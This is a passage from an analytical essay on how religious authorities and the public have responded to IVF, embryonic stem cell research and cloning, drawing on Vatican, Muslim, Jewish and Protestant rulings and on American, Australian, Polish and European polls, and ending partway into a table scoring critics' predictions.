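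A few weeks later the cardinals elected Luciani pope, as John Paul I. Time's *A Swift, Stunning Choice* quoted the interview as a sign that he was "no rigid Pius XII" on scientific questions. He died after 33 days, and some people have since believed he would have changed the teaching on IVF.

But *Time* left out the passage in which Luciani judged IVF itself. Lori Pieper's translation, reprinted in *Pope John Paul I on In Vitro Fertilization* (2017), includes it. Luciani recalled Pius XII's rule that a doctor may help the marital act but may not replace it, and said he saw no valid reason to depart from it. He thought IVF could be wrong even if the parents were blameless, and he worried about an industry of "baby manufacturing". He was speaking without his books and waiting for an official answer from Rome, so nobody can be sure how he would have ruled as pope, but the interview is poor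 evidence that he wanted a change.

The Vatican's doctrinal office gave its official answer nine years after the first IVF birth. The Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith's *Instruction on Respect for Human Life in Its Origin* (1987), usually called *Donum Vitae*, rejected IVF, surrogacy, the freezing of embryos and experiments on them. It also rejected cloning, ten years before scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep. Its ban on research that destroys embryos also applied to work on human embryonic stem cells, which scientists first isolated 11 years later.

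The Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith returned to the subject in *Dignitas Personae* (2008). It declared its 1987 teaching "completely valid" and applied it to newer techniques, such as injecting a single sperm into an egg and testing embryos for genetic disease. It judged research cloning "even more serious" than reproductive cloning, because researchers make the embryo intending to destroy it. Most lawmakers who distinguished between the two treated reproductive cloning as more serious.

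Pope Leo XIV has not changed these teachings. In January 2026 he told ambassadors that the Church rejects any practice that "denies or exploits the origin of life", according to the Washington Examiner's *Pope Leo issues strongest rebuke of abortion and surrogacy yet* (2026). Aleteia (2026) describes his comments on surrogacy as a reaffirmation of existing teaching. In June 2026 he said no doctor should decide on the life of an embryo "on the basis of laboratory algorithms", according to Cardiel's *Pope Leo XIV warns no doctor should ever 'decide on the life'* (2026).

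### The marital act and the embryo

By 1987 the Vatican had two separate arguments against IVF. One, which came from Pius XII, was that a child should result from a sexual act between husband and wife. The other was that people must treat an embryo as a person from conception.

In its marital argument, *Donum Vitae* says that sex in marriage both unites the couple and opens them to having children, and that people may not separate these two meanings. On this view, contraception separates them by preventing conception, and IVF does so by producing a child without sex. IVF also makes the child's existence depend on the skill of technicians, which gives them a kind of mastery over someone who ought to be their equal. The doctrinal office judged IVF wrong even in what it called the "simple case", where a married couple use their own eggs and sperm and no embryo dies, though it considered this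 less wrong than conception with a donor.

The office also considered the obvious objection that a loving marriage as a whole might give the child's conception all the dignity it needs. It answered that each act must be judged in itself and doesn't become good by being part of a loving marriage. This answer is the part of the argument most open to challenge, because it offers little to persuade anyone who doesn't already believe that every conception needs its own sexual act. The point about mastery depends less on that belief, and is close to Kass's worry about manufacture. But doctors in an intensive care unit also have power over whether a newborn lives, and few people think this makes the child a product. The Vatican would presumably reply that those doctors are caring for a child who already exists.

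The argument about embryos starts from the biological claim that fertilisation produces a new human individual, with its own genetic identity, that develops continuously from then on. The doctrinal office conceded that no experiment can detect a soul, and it did not assert as a philosophical claim that an embryo is a person. But it asked how a human individual could not be a person. The Warnock Committee's point about twinning gives one possible answer. *Dignitas Personae* quotes a reply from Pope John Paul II that even the probability that a person is present is enough to prohibit killing an embryo, which means that doubt about when a person begins can never relax the prohibition.

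Another objection is that many embryos also die in natural conception. Kass used this point in 1979 to defend letting unused embryos die. In 2008 the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith answered that people often foresee and intend the losses in IVF. That is a good reply when a clinic discards embryos, because someone decides to discard them. It is weaker when doctors transfer the only embryo they made and it fails to implant.

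The two arguments cover different practices. The Vatican rejects everything in this table except the last item:

| Practice | Does it replace the marital act? | Does it destroy or endanger embryos? |
|---|---|---|
| Inseminating a wife with her husband's sperm instead of sex | Yes | No |
| IVF for a married couple, transferring every embryo | Yes | Not deliberately |
| Freezing eggs for later IVF | Yes | No |
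| Freezing surplus embryos | Only because IVF produced them | Yes |
| Reproductive cloning | Yes | Usually |
| Taking stem cells from a surplus embryo | Only because IVF produced it | Yes |
| Taking stem cells from an adult | No | No |

The Vatican's position on egg freezing shows that its marital argument against IVF does not depend on concern about surplus embryos. A clinic that freezes eggs can avoid creating surplus embryos by fertilising only the eggs it needs, but the Vatican still calls the practice morally unacceptable when the aim is IVF. So no improvement in technique could make IVF acceptable to the Vatican, unless the technique helped a couple conceive through sex. The Vatican also praises the intention of women who want to adopt frozen embryos, but sees problems like those of surrogacy. It concludes that the thousands of abandoned embryos are an injustice that "cannot be resolved".

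### Muslim rulings

Muslim authorities also began from marriage but reached the opposite conclusion about IVF. Al-Azhar, the centre of Sunni learning in Cairo, issued a ruling in 1980, when only a handful of IVF babies had been born, and a council of jurists in Mecca issued another in 1984. *Religious aspects of assisted reproduction* (Sallam and Sallam, 2016), a survey from a fertility centre in Alexandria, summarises the position that Sunni doctors have followed since. IVF is lawful if the egg and sperm come from a husband and wife and the embryo is placed in the wife's womb while they are married. The couple may freeze embryos for later, but a widow or divorced woman may not use them.

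Pius XII had focused on whether a sexual act produced the child, while the Sunni jurists focused on the child's parentage. They also held that an act is permissible unless a text forbids it, so the novelty of IVF counted in its favour, or at least not against it. They still forbade donor sperm because it would confuse the male line of descent.

Sunni rules on embryos are much looser than the Vatican's because Sunni jurists hold that the soul enters the fetus after 120 days. They allow research on embryos before then, including at the much earlier stage when stem cells are taken. At a meeting in Rabat in 2002, Muslim scholars suggested a limit of 14 days, the same as Warnock's. Sunni rules permit research cloning but forbid reproductive cloning, which is closer to the position of the American scientists on the National Academies panel than to the Vatican's.

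Experience made Sunni teaching on surrogacy stricter. In 1984 a council in Mecca ruled that a man's second wife could carry an embryo made with his first wife's egg. The council withdrew this permission in 1985. Sallam and Sallam report that by then men had started marrying second wives to obtain their eggs and then divorcing them. Some scholars have since reopened the question by comparing a surrogate to a wet nurse.

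Shia Muslims, about a tenth of all Muslims, went further in accepting donors. In 1999 Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, ruled that couples could use donated eggs and sperm, because donation involves no sexual intercourse and so no adultery. The child inherits from the donor, not from the infertile parent. To make egg donation more clearly legitimate, the husband could marry the donor for the length of the treatment, since Shia law, unlike Sunni law, recognises temporary marriage. This doesn't work for sperm donation, because a wife can't have a second husband, and Shia scholars have come to doubt whether sperm donation should be allowed. They have discussed letting the wife divorce her infertile husband, accept the donor's sperm and then remarry.

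### Jewish authorities and the duty to have children

Most rabbis permit IVF because they see having children as a religious duty, based on the command in Genesis to "be fruitful and multiply". Some hold that this duty outweighs rules that would otherwise prevent IVF when it is the only way to have a child. Orthodox rabbis, for instance, forbid a man to waste semen, which makes it difficult to provide a sample. Some permit him to collect it during intercourse in a condom without spermicide, and more liberal rabbis allow masturbation because the purpose is to have a child.

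Judaism has no central authority like the Vatican, so a couple may have to look for a rabbi whose view they can accept. Moshe Feinstein, perhaps the most respected Orthodox rabbi of the twentieth century, considered sperm donation a private matter for the couple, though most rabbis forbid it. Those who allow it often prefer a donor who isn't Jewish. This avoids anything like adultery between Jews and makes it less likely that two of the donor's children will unknowingly marry each other. Clinics with Orthodox patients employ women to watch the laboratory staff and make sure they don't mix up eggs or sperm. Much of Jewish teaching on IVF developed around clinics that were already working, and it consists of instructions for using the technology.

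The usual explanation for Jewish support of embryo research is that the soul does not enter the body until 40 days. Sallam and Sallam say that Jewish law accepts embryo research, research cloning and stem cell therapy if they could save lives. But they also say that although a couple may let spare embryos thaw and die, nobody may use them for research and then destroy them, which would rule out taking embryonic stem cells. They cite the same author for both claims, so Jewish support is probably less uniform than they suggest.

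### Other traditions

Eastern Orthodox churches generally reject IVF, but could tolerate it for a couple who can't accept childlessness or adopt, provided that doctors use the couple's own eggs and sperm and make only as many embryos as they transfer. The Catholic Church rejected IVF even in this "simple case". Much like its Sunni neighbours, the Coptic Church, based in Egypt, accepts IVF for a husband and wife but doesn't allow donors.

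Hindu and Buddhist teaching is more permissive, though neither religion has a body that can rule for all its followers. Hindus prefer the egg and sperm to come from a married couple but accept a donor who is a close relative of the husband. Buddhists don't restrict IVF to married couples, and believe a child has the right to meet a donor parent once grown up.

### Protestants and the Southern Baptist vote

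Protestants disagreed about IVF from the start. Ramsey and Fletcher, who took opposite sides in the 1970s, both came from Protestant churches, and no Protestant authority could decide between them. The Church of England softened most clearly. In 1958 the Archbishop of Canterbury wanted to make donor insemination a crime. Sallam and Sallam report that the church now accepts IVF and lets its members decide for themselves about donors, although their summary table lists Anglicans as refusing donation. The church remained concerned about who the parents would be, and objected to using IVF to create a child who would "by design" never have a father.

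Methodists, Lutherans, Presbyterians and many Baptists accept IVF for married couples as long as no embryos are wasted. Ordinary clinics seldom meet that condition, so these churches could approve of IVF for decades while many of their members were breaking the churches' terms.

In June 2024, the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, voted to oppose IVF for the first time (Louisville Public Media, 2024). Four months earlier, Alabama's Supreme Court had ruled that frozen embryos were children under state law. The Catholic News Agency's *Southern Baptist Convention approves resolution opposing IVF* gives that ruling as background to the vote.

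The Southern Baptist Convention's *On the Ethical Realities of Reproductive Technologies* is milder than the headlines about it. The delegates complained that IVF routinely produces more embryos than a woman can safely carry, and cited estimates of 1 to 1.5 million frozen embryos in the United States. They asked Southern Baptists to use only techniques that respect every embryo's right to life, "especially in the number of embryos generated", and to press the government to restrain practices that don't. They also encouraged couples to adopt frozen embryos, a practice the Vatican won't endorse, and welcomed every child born through IVF.

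The delegates used the word "dehumanizing" for methods of sorting embryos by genetic quality, although The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) reported that the resolution applied it to IVF. A couple who made one or two embryos and transferred them all would not obviously break the resolution's instructions. One line of the preamble comes close to the marital argument by calling the bodily union of husband and wife the only normal setting for procreation, but the instructions rest almost entirely on the embryo argument, which would also rule out embryonic stem cell research.

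Some delegates found even this too strong. Daniel Taylor, a deacon from Michigan, told the meeting about a godson born through IVF and said, "Because of him, I thank God for IVF." The resolution is not binding. Kristen Ferguson, who chaired the committee responsible for it, expected "much stronger language" in future but said Southern Baptists were not ready for it, according to The Week's *Southern Baptists vote to oppose IVF*. Baptist Message's *Messengers adopt 2026 SBC resolutions* (2026) reports that delegates adopted 11 resolutions in June 2026. The Baptist Standard's *SBC adopts set of hot-button resolutions, elects officers* (2026) lists immigration, antisemitism and political violence among the subjects, but not IVF.

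The Southern Baptist vote counts against the view that resistance fades with use. These churches became more critical of IVF after 46 years of its use, when many members knew a child born through it. Familiarity did not stop them from objecting, but it seems to have affected what they were willing to condemn, since the delegates criticised the number of embryos and praised the children.

### What believers think

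Ordinary believers are far more accepting of IVF than the strictest religious teaching. In Gallup's *Americans Back IVF; Divide on Morality of Destroying Embryos*, a poll from May 2024, 63% of Americans who attend services every week called IVF morally acceptable, compared with 77% of those who attend monthly or nearly every week and 91% of those who seldom or never attend. These groups include all religions, so many of the weekly attenders belong to churches that never forbade IVF. A better test is Pew's finding that 71% of Catholics who attend Mass weekly wanted the church to allow it.

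The embryo argument has kept more of its influence than the marital one. Most weekly attenders in Gallup's poll thought it wrong to destroy frozen embryos, and 62% favoured some legal protection for embryos. As 63% accepted IVF, at least a quarter of weekly attenders must both accept IVF and favour legal protection (63 + 62 − 100 = 25). These views are consistent if they have in mind a form of IVF that wastes no embryos, but that isn't what most clinics offer.

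Most Americans had already rejected the marital argument on contraception. Our Sunday Visitor's *Gallup poll* (2024), a report in the Catholic press, explains that the church opposes artificial contraception and IVF for the same reason, because each separates the loving side of sex from the life-giving side. Birth control and IVF were the two most widely accepted practices on Gallup's list, at 90% and 82%. Someone who sees nothing wrong with using the pill has little reason to object to IVF on the same principle.

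Polish bishops have spoken about IVF more harshly than the Vatican has. In 2007 a council of bishops called it "sophisticated abortion", and in 2010 an archbishop threatened to excommunicate members of parliament who voted for it. Another, speaking before 100,000 pilgrims, told children born through IVF that dozens of others had died or been killed so that one of them could be born.

The bishops persuaded relatively few people that IVF is a sin. Grygiel, Borowik and Zwierżdżyński (2025), in *Religiosity of Roman Catholics in Poland*, analysed a survey from February 2020 that asked 874 Polish Catholics how far they agreed with seven descriptions of IVF. Only 16.4% agreed that it was a sin. On a scale from 1 to 5, average agreement was 4.45 for "chance to have offspring", 2.65 for "killing embryos" and 2.23 for "sin". Some respondents may therefore agree with the bishops that IVF kills embryos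 but not that it is a sin.

More devout Catholics were more likely to call IVF a sin, with a correlation of 0.40, which is fairly strong for a survey of this kind but leaves 84% of the variation unexplained. Grygiel and colleagues found that "sin" was the description most closely connected to the others, and suggest that devout people who stopped seeing IVF as sinful would also drop their other objections. A survey taken once can't show this. Someone may call IVF a sin because they think it kills embryos, and then a priest who stopped using the word would do little to change their opposition.

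Religious teaching may have affected public funding of IVF in Poland more than it affected Poles' moral views. IVF accounted for 1.7% of births in Poland in 2016, against 6.6% in Denmark and 7.1% in Spain. Grygiel and colleagues think that the church's opposition and the lack of state money probably limited its use. Spain is also traditionally Catholic, so doctrine alone can't explain the difference. In November 2023, just after a coalition of left, centre and liberal parties won the elections, the Polish parliament ordered the health ministry to spend at least 500 million złoty a year on IVF treatment. Archbishop Stanisław Gądecki objected, but President Andrzej Duda signed the law.

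### Alabama and the return of the embryo question

American politicians had also supported IVF for decades without deciding what an embryo is. The Alabama ruling of February 2024 made that harder. Clinics that had stopped treatment for fear of liability resumed it within weeks, after the state passed a law protecting them from prosecution.

The dispute followed a political change and was not caused by anything new about IVF. Catholic teaching had made the same claim about embryos since at least 1987, and clinics had been freezing them for about as long. But in 2022 the US Supreme Court had overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the decision that protected abortion, and Democrats presented the Alabama ruling as a direct result. When Gallup published its poll in 2024, Alabama was one of four states whose laws gave embryos some protection, and legislators in 12 more had introduced bills to do so.

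The speed of the response shows how politically risky interfering with IVF had become, even in a conservative state. Most people in the South told Gallup they favoured legal protection for embryos, and Republicans who agreed with them were quick to say they also supported IVF. But the legislators left the court's view of embryos in place, so Alabama now protects clinics that discard frozen embryos even though it in effect counts those embryos as children.

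## How far public opinion moved

Most religious authorities kept their original position on IVF, but the public became more favourable to it, at least in Australia, where pollsters kept asking about the same thing. Most Americans supported IVF within two weeks of the first IVF birth. A majority of Americans has never accepted cloning, and acceptance of both cloning and embryonic stem cell research has fallen slightly since about 2020.

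The longest series of polls come from the United States and Australia. Gallup's *Stem Cell Research* has a figure for every year since 2002, and Gallup has asked about cloning almost every year since 2001. *Community attitudes to assisted reproductive technology* (Kovacs, Morgan and colleagues, 2003) reviews 14 Australian surveys by the polling company Roy Morgan. *High and growing disapproval of sex-selection technology in Australia* (Kippen, Gray and Evans, 2018) compares two surveys about using IVF to choose a child's sex.

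| Practice and country | Answer counted | First reading | High or low point | Last reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IVF, United States | In favour (1978), morally acceptable (2024) | 60% (1978) | | 82% (2024) |
| IVF for infertile married couples, Australia | Approve | 77% (1981) | about 69% (1982) | 86% (2001) |
| Surrogacy, Australia | Approve | 32% (1982) | | 30% if paid, 53% if unpaid (1993) |
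| Donor sperm for single women, Australia | Approve | 18% (1993) | | 38% (2000) |
| Choosing a child's sex by IVF, Australia | Strongly disapprove | 31% (2007) | | 40% (2016) |
| Embryonic stem cell research, United States | Morally acceptable | 52% (2002) | 66% (2018 and 2020) | 59% (2026) |
| Cloning humans, United States | Morally acceptable | 7% (2001) | 16% (2018) | 9% (2026) |
| Cloning animals, United States | Morally acceptable | 31% (2001) | 40% (2018) | 27% (2026) |

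The American IVF figures come from two different questions, so they don't form a single series. In 2024, Gallup included IVF in its annual poll on moral issues for the first time.

### Support in August 1978

Gallup interviewed Americans between 4 and 7 August 1978, when Louise Brown was less than two weeks old. It found 60% in favour of IVF and 27% opposed, and 53% said they would be willing to use it if they could not otherwise have a child. Kiefer (2003), in *Gallup Brain*, puts opposition at 28% and the sample at 2,684 people, which gives a margin of error of about two points, too small to explain the majority in favour.

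Gallup's wording may have increased support for IVF. Interviewers explained that a doctor had fertilised the woman's egg with her husband's sperm, and that the baby "was born like other babies". They then said that some people opposed the operation as "not natural", while others favoured it because it gave a married couple a child they could not otherwise have, and asked which view was closer to the respondent's own. This set a vague objection against a concrete benefit, and people who worried about birth defects or discarded embryos had no answer that matched their concern.

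Louis Harris's company conducted a second poll, telephoning 1,501 American women between 4 and 6 August. According to its summary, which the Ethics Advisory Board reprinted, 52% approved of the procedure, 24% disapproved and 24% were unsure. Among the women in Gallup's sample, 61% were in favour. Harris's margin of error was about 2.5 points, so its poll doesn't quite prove that a majority of women approved. But supporters outnumbered opponents by about two to one in both polls.

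The women in the Harris poll attached conditions to their support. While 85% thought IVF should be available to married couples who could not otherwise have children, 75% would allow it only after every other method had failed. Most (63%) would prohibit it until further tests showed whether it caused birth defects. Half opposed federal money for the research, and 42% supported it. More thought an infertile couple should adopt (42%) than use IVF (16%).

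Support also varied widely between groups. In Gallup's poll, 74% of people with a college education favoured IVF, compared with 30% of those with only a grade school education. Among people under 30, 71% were in favour, compared with 47% of those aged 50 and over. Non-white Americans were almost evenly split, with 39% in favour and 41% opposed. Of the people who could explain the procedure correctly, 75% favoured it, compared with 53% of those who could not, and Gallup concluded that understanding was a key to approval. But people who could explain it were also more likely to be young and educated, so their age and education may explain their approval.

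### Whether Americans became more favourable

The 1969 Harris poll, which Bailey cited in Reason, is the only American poll from before the first IVF birth, and it is hard to compare with later ones. Weber, quoting Henig, reports that over half of American adults then thought IVF, artificial insemination and surrogacy were against God's will and would encourage promiscuity. Gallup ran the 1978 poll that Weber calls "the same poll", and used a different question.

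It is also unclear how much moral disapproval people expressed when they called something "against God's will". In CNN/Time's *America* (1997), 74% of respondents called human cloning against God's will, but 89% called it morally unacceptable. With IVF, the first answer might have been more common than the second, since a person could think that IVF defied God's plan and still not want to deny it to a neighbour. In Harris's 1978 poll, 30% of the women who disapproved gave moral or religious reasons, which is about 7% of the whole sample and far below the majority of 1969. However, the women in 1978 had to think of these reasons themselves, and people mention fewer objections when nobody suggests any.

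The later increase from 60% to 82% is uncertain too. Differently worded American polls from 2024 ranged from about 62% to 82% favourable, a gap almost as large as the apparent change over 46 years. The Conversation also compares differently worded polls when it describes a significant decrease from 28% opposed in 1978 to the 12% who told Pew in 2013 that IVF was morally wrong. Pew let people answer that IVF was not a moral issue, and 46% did, but Gallup offered no such answer in 1978.

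The difference between age groups is a better reason to think that support grew. People aged 50 or over were the least favourable group in 1978, and nearly all of them had died by 2024. If nobody had changed their mind, and later generations had been as favourable as people under 30 were in 1978, approval would still have risen to around 70% as younger people replaced older ones.

Opinion on surplus embryos seems to have changed much less. In Harris's poll, 45% of women would have let doctors fertilise several eggs and discard all but one of the embryos, and 40% would not. In 2024, 49% of Americans told Gallup that destroying frozen embryos from IVF was morally acceptable, and 43% said it was wrong. The comparison is rough, because Harris asked only women, and asked what doctors should be allowed to do. But the gap was five or six points both times, and both sides grew slightly as fewer people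 were unsure. AP-NORC's *Most support protecting access to IVF* (2024) reports that only a quarter of adults would make it illegal to destroy the embryos, while about a third opposed such a law and four in ten neither supported nor opposed it.

### Australia's repeated question

The Australian surveys are better evidence of a change because Roy Morgan's interviewers kept asking about the same simple case, a married couple who couldn't have children. They asked whether people approved of IVF "for helping" such couples. This wording favored IVF, but it should have affected the early and late surveys about equally. Two of the five researchers who reviewed the results worked for an IVF provider, though the polling company did the interviewing.

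Approval began at 77% in July 1981 and fell eight points within a year. Each survey covered about 1,000 people, so sampling error would seldom produce a fall of more than four points. The true margin is somewhat wider, because interviewers visited ten neighbouring homes at a time and neighbours tend to resemble each other, but the dip was probably real. Kovacs and colleagues suggest that it followed bad publicity about matters such as discarding embryos.

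Approval recovered slowly. It averaged 74.8% (95% range 73.0–76.6%) in the nine surveys between July 1982 and January 1997, and 85.6% (83.0–88.2%) in the three between October 2000 and November 2001, so sampling error is very unlikely to explain the rise. Kovacs and colleagues think it may have come from frequent discussion in the media and from the growing number of IVF babies, who by then made up nearly 2% of Australian births. Familiarity could explain this later rise, but not why 77% already approved in 1981, when Australia had only just begun to have IVF babies.

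*The Australian Community Does Not Support Gender Selection by IVF* (Kovacs, McCrann and colleagues, 2013) reports that support for IVF had reached 91% in a 2011 telephone poll of 650 people. That would be a further increase, larger than sampling error. But the three questions printed in the paper are all about choosing a baby's sex, so it is unclear what question produced the 91%. Roy Morgan had also switched from home visits to telephone interviews.

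### Approval for whom, and for what

People who approved of IVF for a married couple did not necessarily approve of it for anyone else. In Harris's 1978 poll, 22% of women thought it should be available to single women who couldn't have children, and 11% thought it should be available to lesbians or gay men.

Attitudes to treating single and lesbian women changed faster than attitudes to IVF itself. Between 1993 and 2000, Australians' approval of donor sperm for single women rose from 18% to 38%, and for lesbian women from 7% to 31%. Both increases are several times larger than sampling error would normally produce. In 2000, more than half of Australians still disapproved in each case.

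*Beliefs, attitudes and funding of assisted reproductive technology* (Fauser, Boivin and colleagues, 2019) reports a survey of 6,110 people in six European countries, in which 61% supported IVF for single women and 64% supported it for female couples. Support was highest in Spain (just over 80% for each) and lowest in Italy (50% and 46%). The true figures for these countries were probably lower, because the respondents had volunteered for an online panel in which people under 45 were over-represented, and younger people were more supportive. Among those aged 16 to 24, 70% supported IVF for single women, compared with 45% of those aged 55 and over.

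Approval of surrogacy depended partly on whether the surrogate was paid. In 1982, 32% of Australians approved of a woman carrying another couple's embryo and giving them the baby, 44% disapproved and 24% were undecided, but the question didn't mention payment. In 1993 Roy Morgan asked about paid and unpaid surrogacy separately, and found that 30% approved of paid surrogacy and 59% opposed it, while 53% approved of unpaid surrogacy. The flat line for commercial surrogacy in the table therefore partly reflects a change of question, though that change doesn't explain the 23-point gap between the two approval figures in 1993. In the United States, the Los Angeles Times' *Most Favor Surrogacy, but Not for Convenience, Survey Finds* reports that 15% of people in a 1987 poll approved of surrogacy in any circumstances, 43% in certain circumstances and 32% in none.

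In some cases approval grew while disapproval stayed the same. Australian support for letting couples donate spare embryos rose from 45% in 1982 to 65% in 1993, while disapproval was 30% in both years. The share of undecided people fell from 25% to 5%. Individuals may have moved in both directions, but the net gain in support came from the undecided.

Opinion hardened most clearly on sex selection, which Australia has banned since 2004 except for medical reasons. About two-thirds of Australians disapproved of using IVF to choose a baby's sex in both 2007 and 2016, but the share who strongly disapproved rose from 31% to 40%. With samples of 2,781 and 1,267 people, the margin of error on that increase is about three points. The fall in the response rate from 42% to 25% is a bigger concern, because the second survey would exaggerate the change if people with strong views were more likely to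 reply. Approval also rose slightly, from 6% to 9%, but this may be chance.

Kippen and colleagues also asked about an imaginary pill that would let parents choose a boy or a girl. Over 70% thought it should be illegal, although it would involve no laboratory, abortion or discarded embryo, so most Australians seem to object to the choice itself. Most don't object to all embryo selection, since 58% would allow IVF to choose a child's sex for medical reasons.

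The two Australian papers report conflicting results for young people. In the 2011 telephone poll, people aged 18 to 34 were more willing than older people to allow sex selection, and Kovacs and colleagues speculated that opinion might soften in future. But in the postal surveys, young adults were more likely than people over 65 to disapprove strongly. The wording may explain the difference. In the telephone poll, Roy Morgan asked whether parents should be allowed to "select the gender of their baby", while the postal question was about using IVF "to avoid" children of a certain sex, which sounds more like discrimination. The telephone poll also included only 148 people aged 18 to 34.

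### Embryonic stem cells

In 2002, 52% of Americans told Gallup that medical research using stem cells from human embryos was morally acceptable, and 39% said it was wrong. By 2007 the figures were 64% and 30%. This increase in acceptance was well beyond sampling error for Gallup's usual polls of about 1,000 people, and it happened while President Bush was restricting federal money for the research. After that, acceptance mostly stayed between 57% and 66%. The low of 57% came in May 2009, two months after President Obama lifted the restriction.

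The annual question doesn't mention where the embryos come from, though people's support depends a lot on this. In early August 2001 Gallup asked about federal funding for research on three kinds of embryo. Support was 55% for embryos that fertility clinics would discard, 46% for embryos that scientists made for research and 28% for embryos they made by cloning. Both sides could therefore cite the same poll truthfully, with advocates reporting that most Americans backed stem cell research and opponents reporting that two-thirds rejected it.

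Many people hadn't thought much about embryonic stem cell research. In July 2001, 60% were following the debate not too closely or not at all. When Bush announced his policy on 9 August, a quarter of the people Gallup reached that evening had no opinion of it. Within three days, only 6% had no opinion, and both approval and disapproval had risen by nine or ten points.

Support for public funding did not rise as moral acceptance grew. In October 2004, 55% wanted the government to ease or remove its funding limits, compared with 52% in February 2009.

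### Cloning never gained a majority

In 1997, days after the news of Dolly the cloned sheep, 93% of Americans told CNN/Time that cloning humans was a bad idea, and 7% said they would clone themselves if they could. In 1978, 53% had said they would use IVF. Bailey could object that the comparison is unfair, because Americans in 1978 had just seen IVF produce a healthy baby, while those polled in 1997 had only seen a cloned sheep.

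The reasons that opponents of human cloning gave suggest that a healthy clone would not persuade most of them, although people may not know what would change their minds. Jones and Carroll (2001), in *Americans Oppose Idea of Human Cloning*, report a Time/CNN poll that asked opponents for their main reason. About a third cited their religious beliefs, 22% said cloning would interfere with individuality, 22% feared that people would use it for questionable purposes, and only 14% said the technology was dangerous. More than 80% of Americans opposed human cloning, both among those who considered religion important and among those who did not.

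Only a minority supported cloning even to help infertile couples, the purpose that made IVF popular. In the same poll, 20% thought cloning would be justified to help infertile couples who didn't want to adopt, and 10% to let parents copy a child who had died. Yankelovich Partners' *America* (1998) found 33% support for using cloning to give IVF patients more embryos. By contrast, Harris had found that 85% of women would make IVF available to infertile married couples.

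The share of Americans who tell Gallup that human cloning is morally acceptable has never exceeded 16% in its annual poll. The margin of error is about two points, so sampling error could not plausibly hide a majority. The rise from 7% in 2001 to 16% in 2018 was real, but the 2026 figure of 9% is too close to the 2001 figure to count as a change.

Polls found majority support for research cloning under some wordings. In November 2001, 54% of Americans supported cloning that would not lead to a birth but might help find treatments for disease. In another Gallup poll from about that time, 59% favoured cloning organs for transplants, but only 34% favoured cloning "human embryos for use in medical research". The questions that got 54% and 34% support were about much the same practice, but only the first mentioned treatments for disease and only the second used the word "embryos".

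Animal cloning is a test of the view that resistance to a technology fades as people use it, because cloning has existed since 1996 and companies sell it. Gallup found 31% acceptance in 2001 and 27% in 2026. But few Americans have knowingly encountered a cloned animal, and Gallup's sample includes few people who have used cloning, such as owners of polo ponies.

### The recent fall

Since 2018, acceptance has fallen by 7 percentage points for both embryonic stem cell research and human cloning, and by 13 for animal cloning. Each fall is larger than sampling error would usually produce. But acceptance was at its highest, or equal highest, in 2018 in all three series, so measuring from that year makes the declines look bigger. Acceptance of animal cloning was 32% in 2017, 40% in 2018 and 31% in 2019, so the 40% was probably an outlier.

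Averaging three polls at each end gives a fairer comparison. Between 2018–2020 and the latest three polls, acceptance fell from about 65% to 62% for stem cell research, from 13% to 10% for human cloning and from 35% to 32% for animal cloning. Each set of three polls covers around 3,000 people, so the margin of error on these differences is about 2.4 points, or 1.6 for human cloning. All three falls are probably real, but small. The fall for animal cloning depends entirely on the 2026 poll, and the fall for stem cell research only returned acceptance to its 2015–2017 average.

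Acceptance of stem cell research fell, but opposition didn't grow. The share of people who called it morally wrong went from 31% in 2020 to 29% in 2026, while the share with no opinion rose from 1% to 8%. If the US government's decision in January 2026 to stop reviewing new stem cell lines affected public opinion, it made people less sure rather than more opposed. Opposition to animal cloning did grow, from 59% in 2025 to 64% in 2026.

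Americans have also become stricter about practices that have nothing to do with laboratories. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors*, on the May 2026 poll, shows that acceptance fell significantly since 2025 for five of 20 practices: animal cloning, birth control, gambling, sex between teenagers and having a baby outside marriage. Acceptance of birth control was 83%, the lowest since Gallup began asking about it in 2012. So the recent change may have little to do with views of cloning or stem cells in particular. IVF was not among the 20 practices, so the poll can't show whether support for it has fallen too.

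### Whether critics were mistaken for the public

The Center for Genetics and Society accuses some commentators of rewriting the history of IVF by telling people who dislike cloning that they will get used to it, as the public supposedly did with IVF. According to the Center, the public's first reaction to IVF was "fascination and approval". The Center campaigns against human cloning, so it has a reason to prefer this account, but the polls of August 1978 support it. The Conversation also concludes that press coverage and the hostility of anti-abortion groups gave a false picture of what most people thought.

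IVF had vocal critics. Time's *To Fool or Not with Mother Nature* quoted Leo Abse, a British MP who said the issue was "how far we play God" and planned to raise it in Parliament, but it also reported that some thinkers saw no problem with IVF. In the 1980s, British MPs voted heavily for Enoch Powell's bill to ban embryo research, but they may have been more opposed to it than the public was. Eubios' *Abstracts on Assisted Reproduction 1986-1990* summarises a 1986 British study of 1,716 women, in which 94% favoured IVF and 76% approved of research on embryos up to 14 days. The women were patients at infertility, antenatal and family planning clinics, so they were probably more favourable than the country as a whole.

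It is harder to say what the public thought before Louise Brown's birth. Bernard Barber, a sociologist who advised the Ethics Advisory Board, wrote that the ethical debate of the early 1970s had stayed among "small and knowledgeable elites". The *Hastings Center Report*, a leading bioethics journal, had published no article on human IVF in its first eight years. If Barber was right, most Americans had no settled view of IVF to change in 1978. The 1969 Harris poll suggests that they disliked the idea when a pollster raised it, but people can answer a question about something they have never considered. A poll from the spring of 1978 would show whether the birth changed their minds, but none seems to exist.

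The critics also had more public support than the 60% figure suggests. Kass had asked for a voluntary moratorium until researchers knew more about the risk to children. In August 1978, after a healthy child had been born, 63% of the women in the Harris poll still wanted doctors to wait for more tests.

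## Which predicted harms came about

Doctors did not wait for the further tests that most women in the Harris poll wanted, but researchers have since compared hundreds of thousands of IVF children with other children. They found some extra risk, but far less than the gloomiest critics had expected. The critics' forecasts of what clinics would store and sell were more accurate.

Scoring a prediction fairly means knowing who made it and when, and deciding what would count as the harm before looking at what happened. A prediction is borne out if events matched it closely. It is partly borne out if the harm was much milder or rarer than the critic expected, or if only some of it happened. It is not borne out if the harm had a fair chance to appear by 2026 and did not. It is not testable if the harm depended on a step that nobody took. Promises can be scored the same way. These verdicts are only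 about events and don't settle moral questions, such as whether freezing embryos is wrong.

| Who and when | Prediction | What would count | What happened by 2026 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watson, early 1970s | IVF babies would have defects, and some would have to be killed | Severe abnormality in a large share of children | Most children are healthy | Not borne out |
| Kass, 1971 | IVF might injure the child | More defects or illness than after ordinary conception | Small extra risks, partly due to the parents' infertility | Partly borne out |
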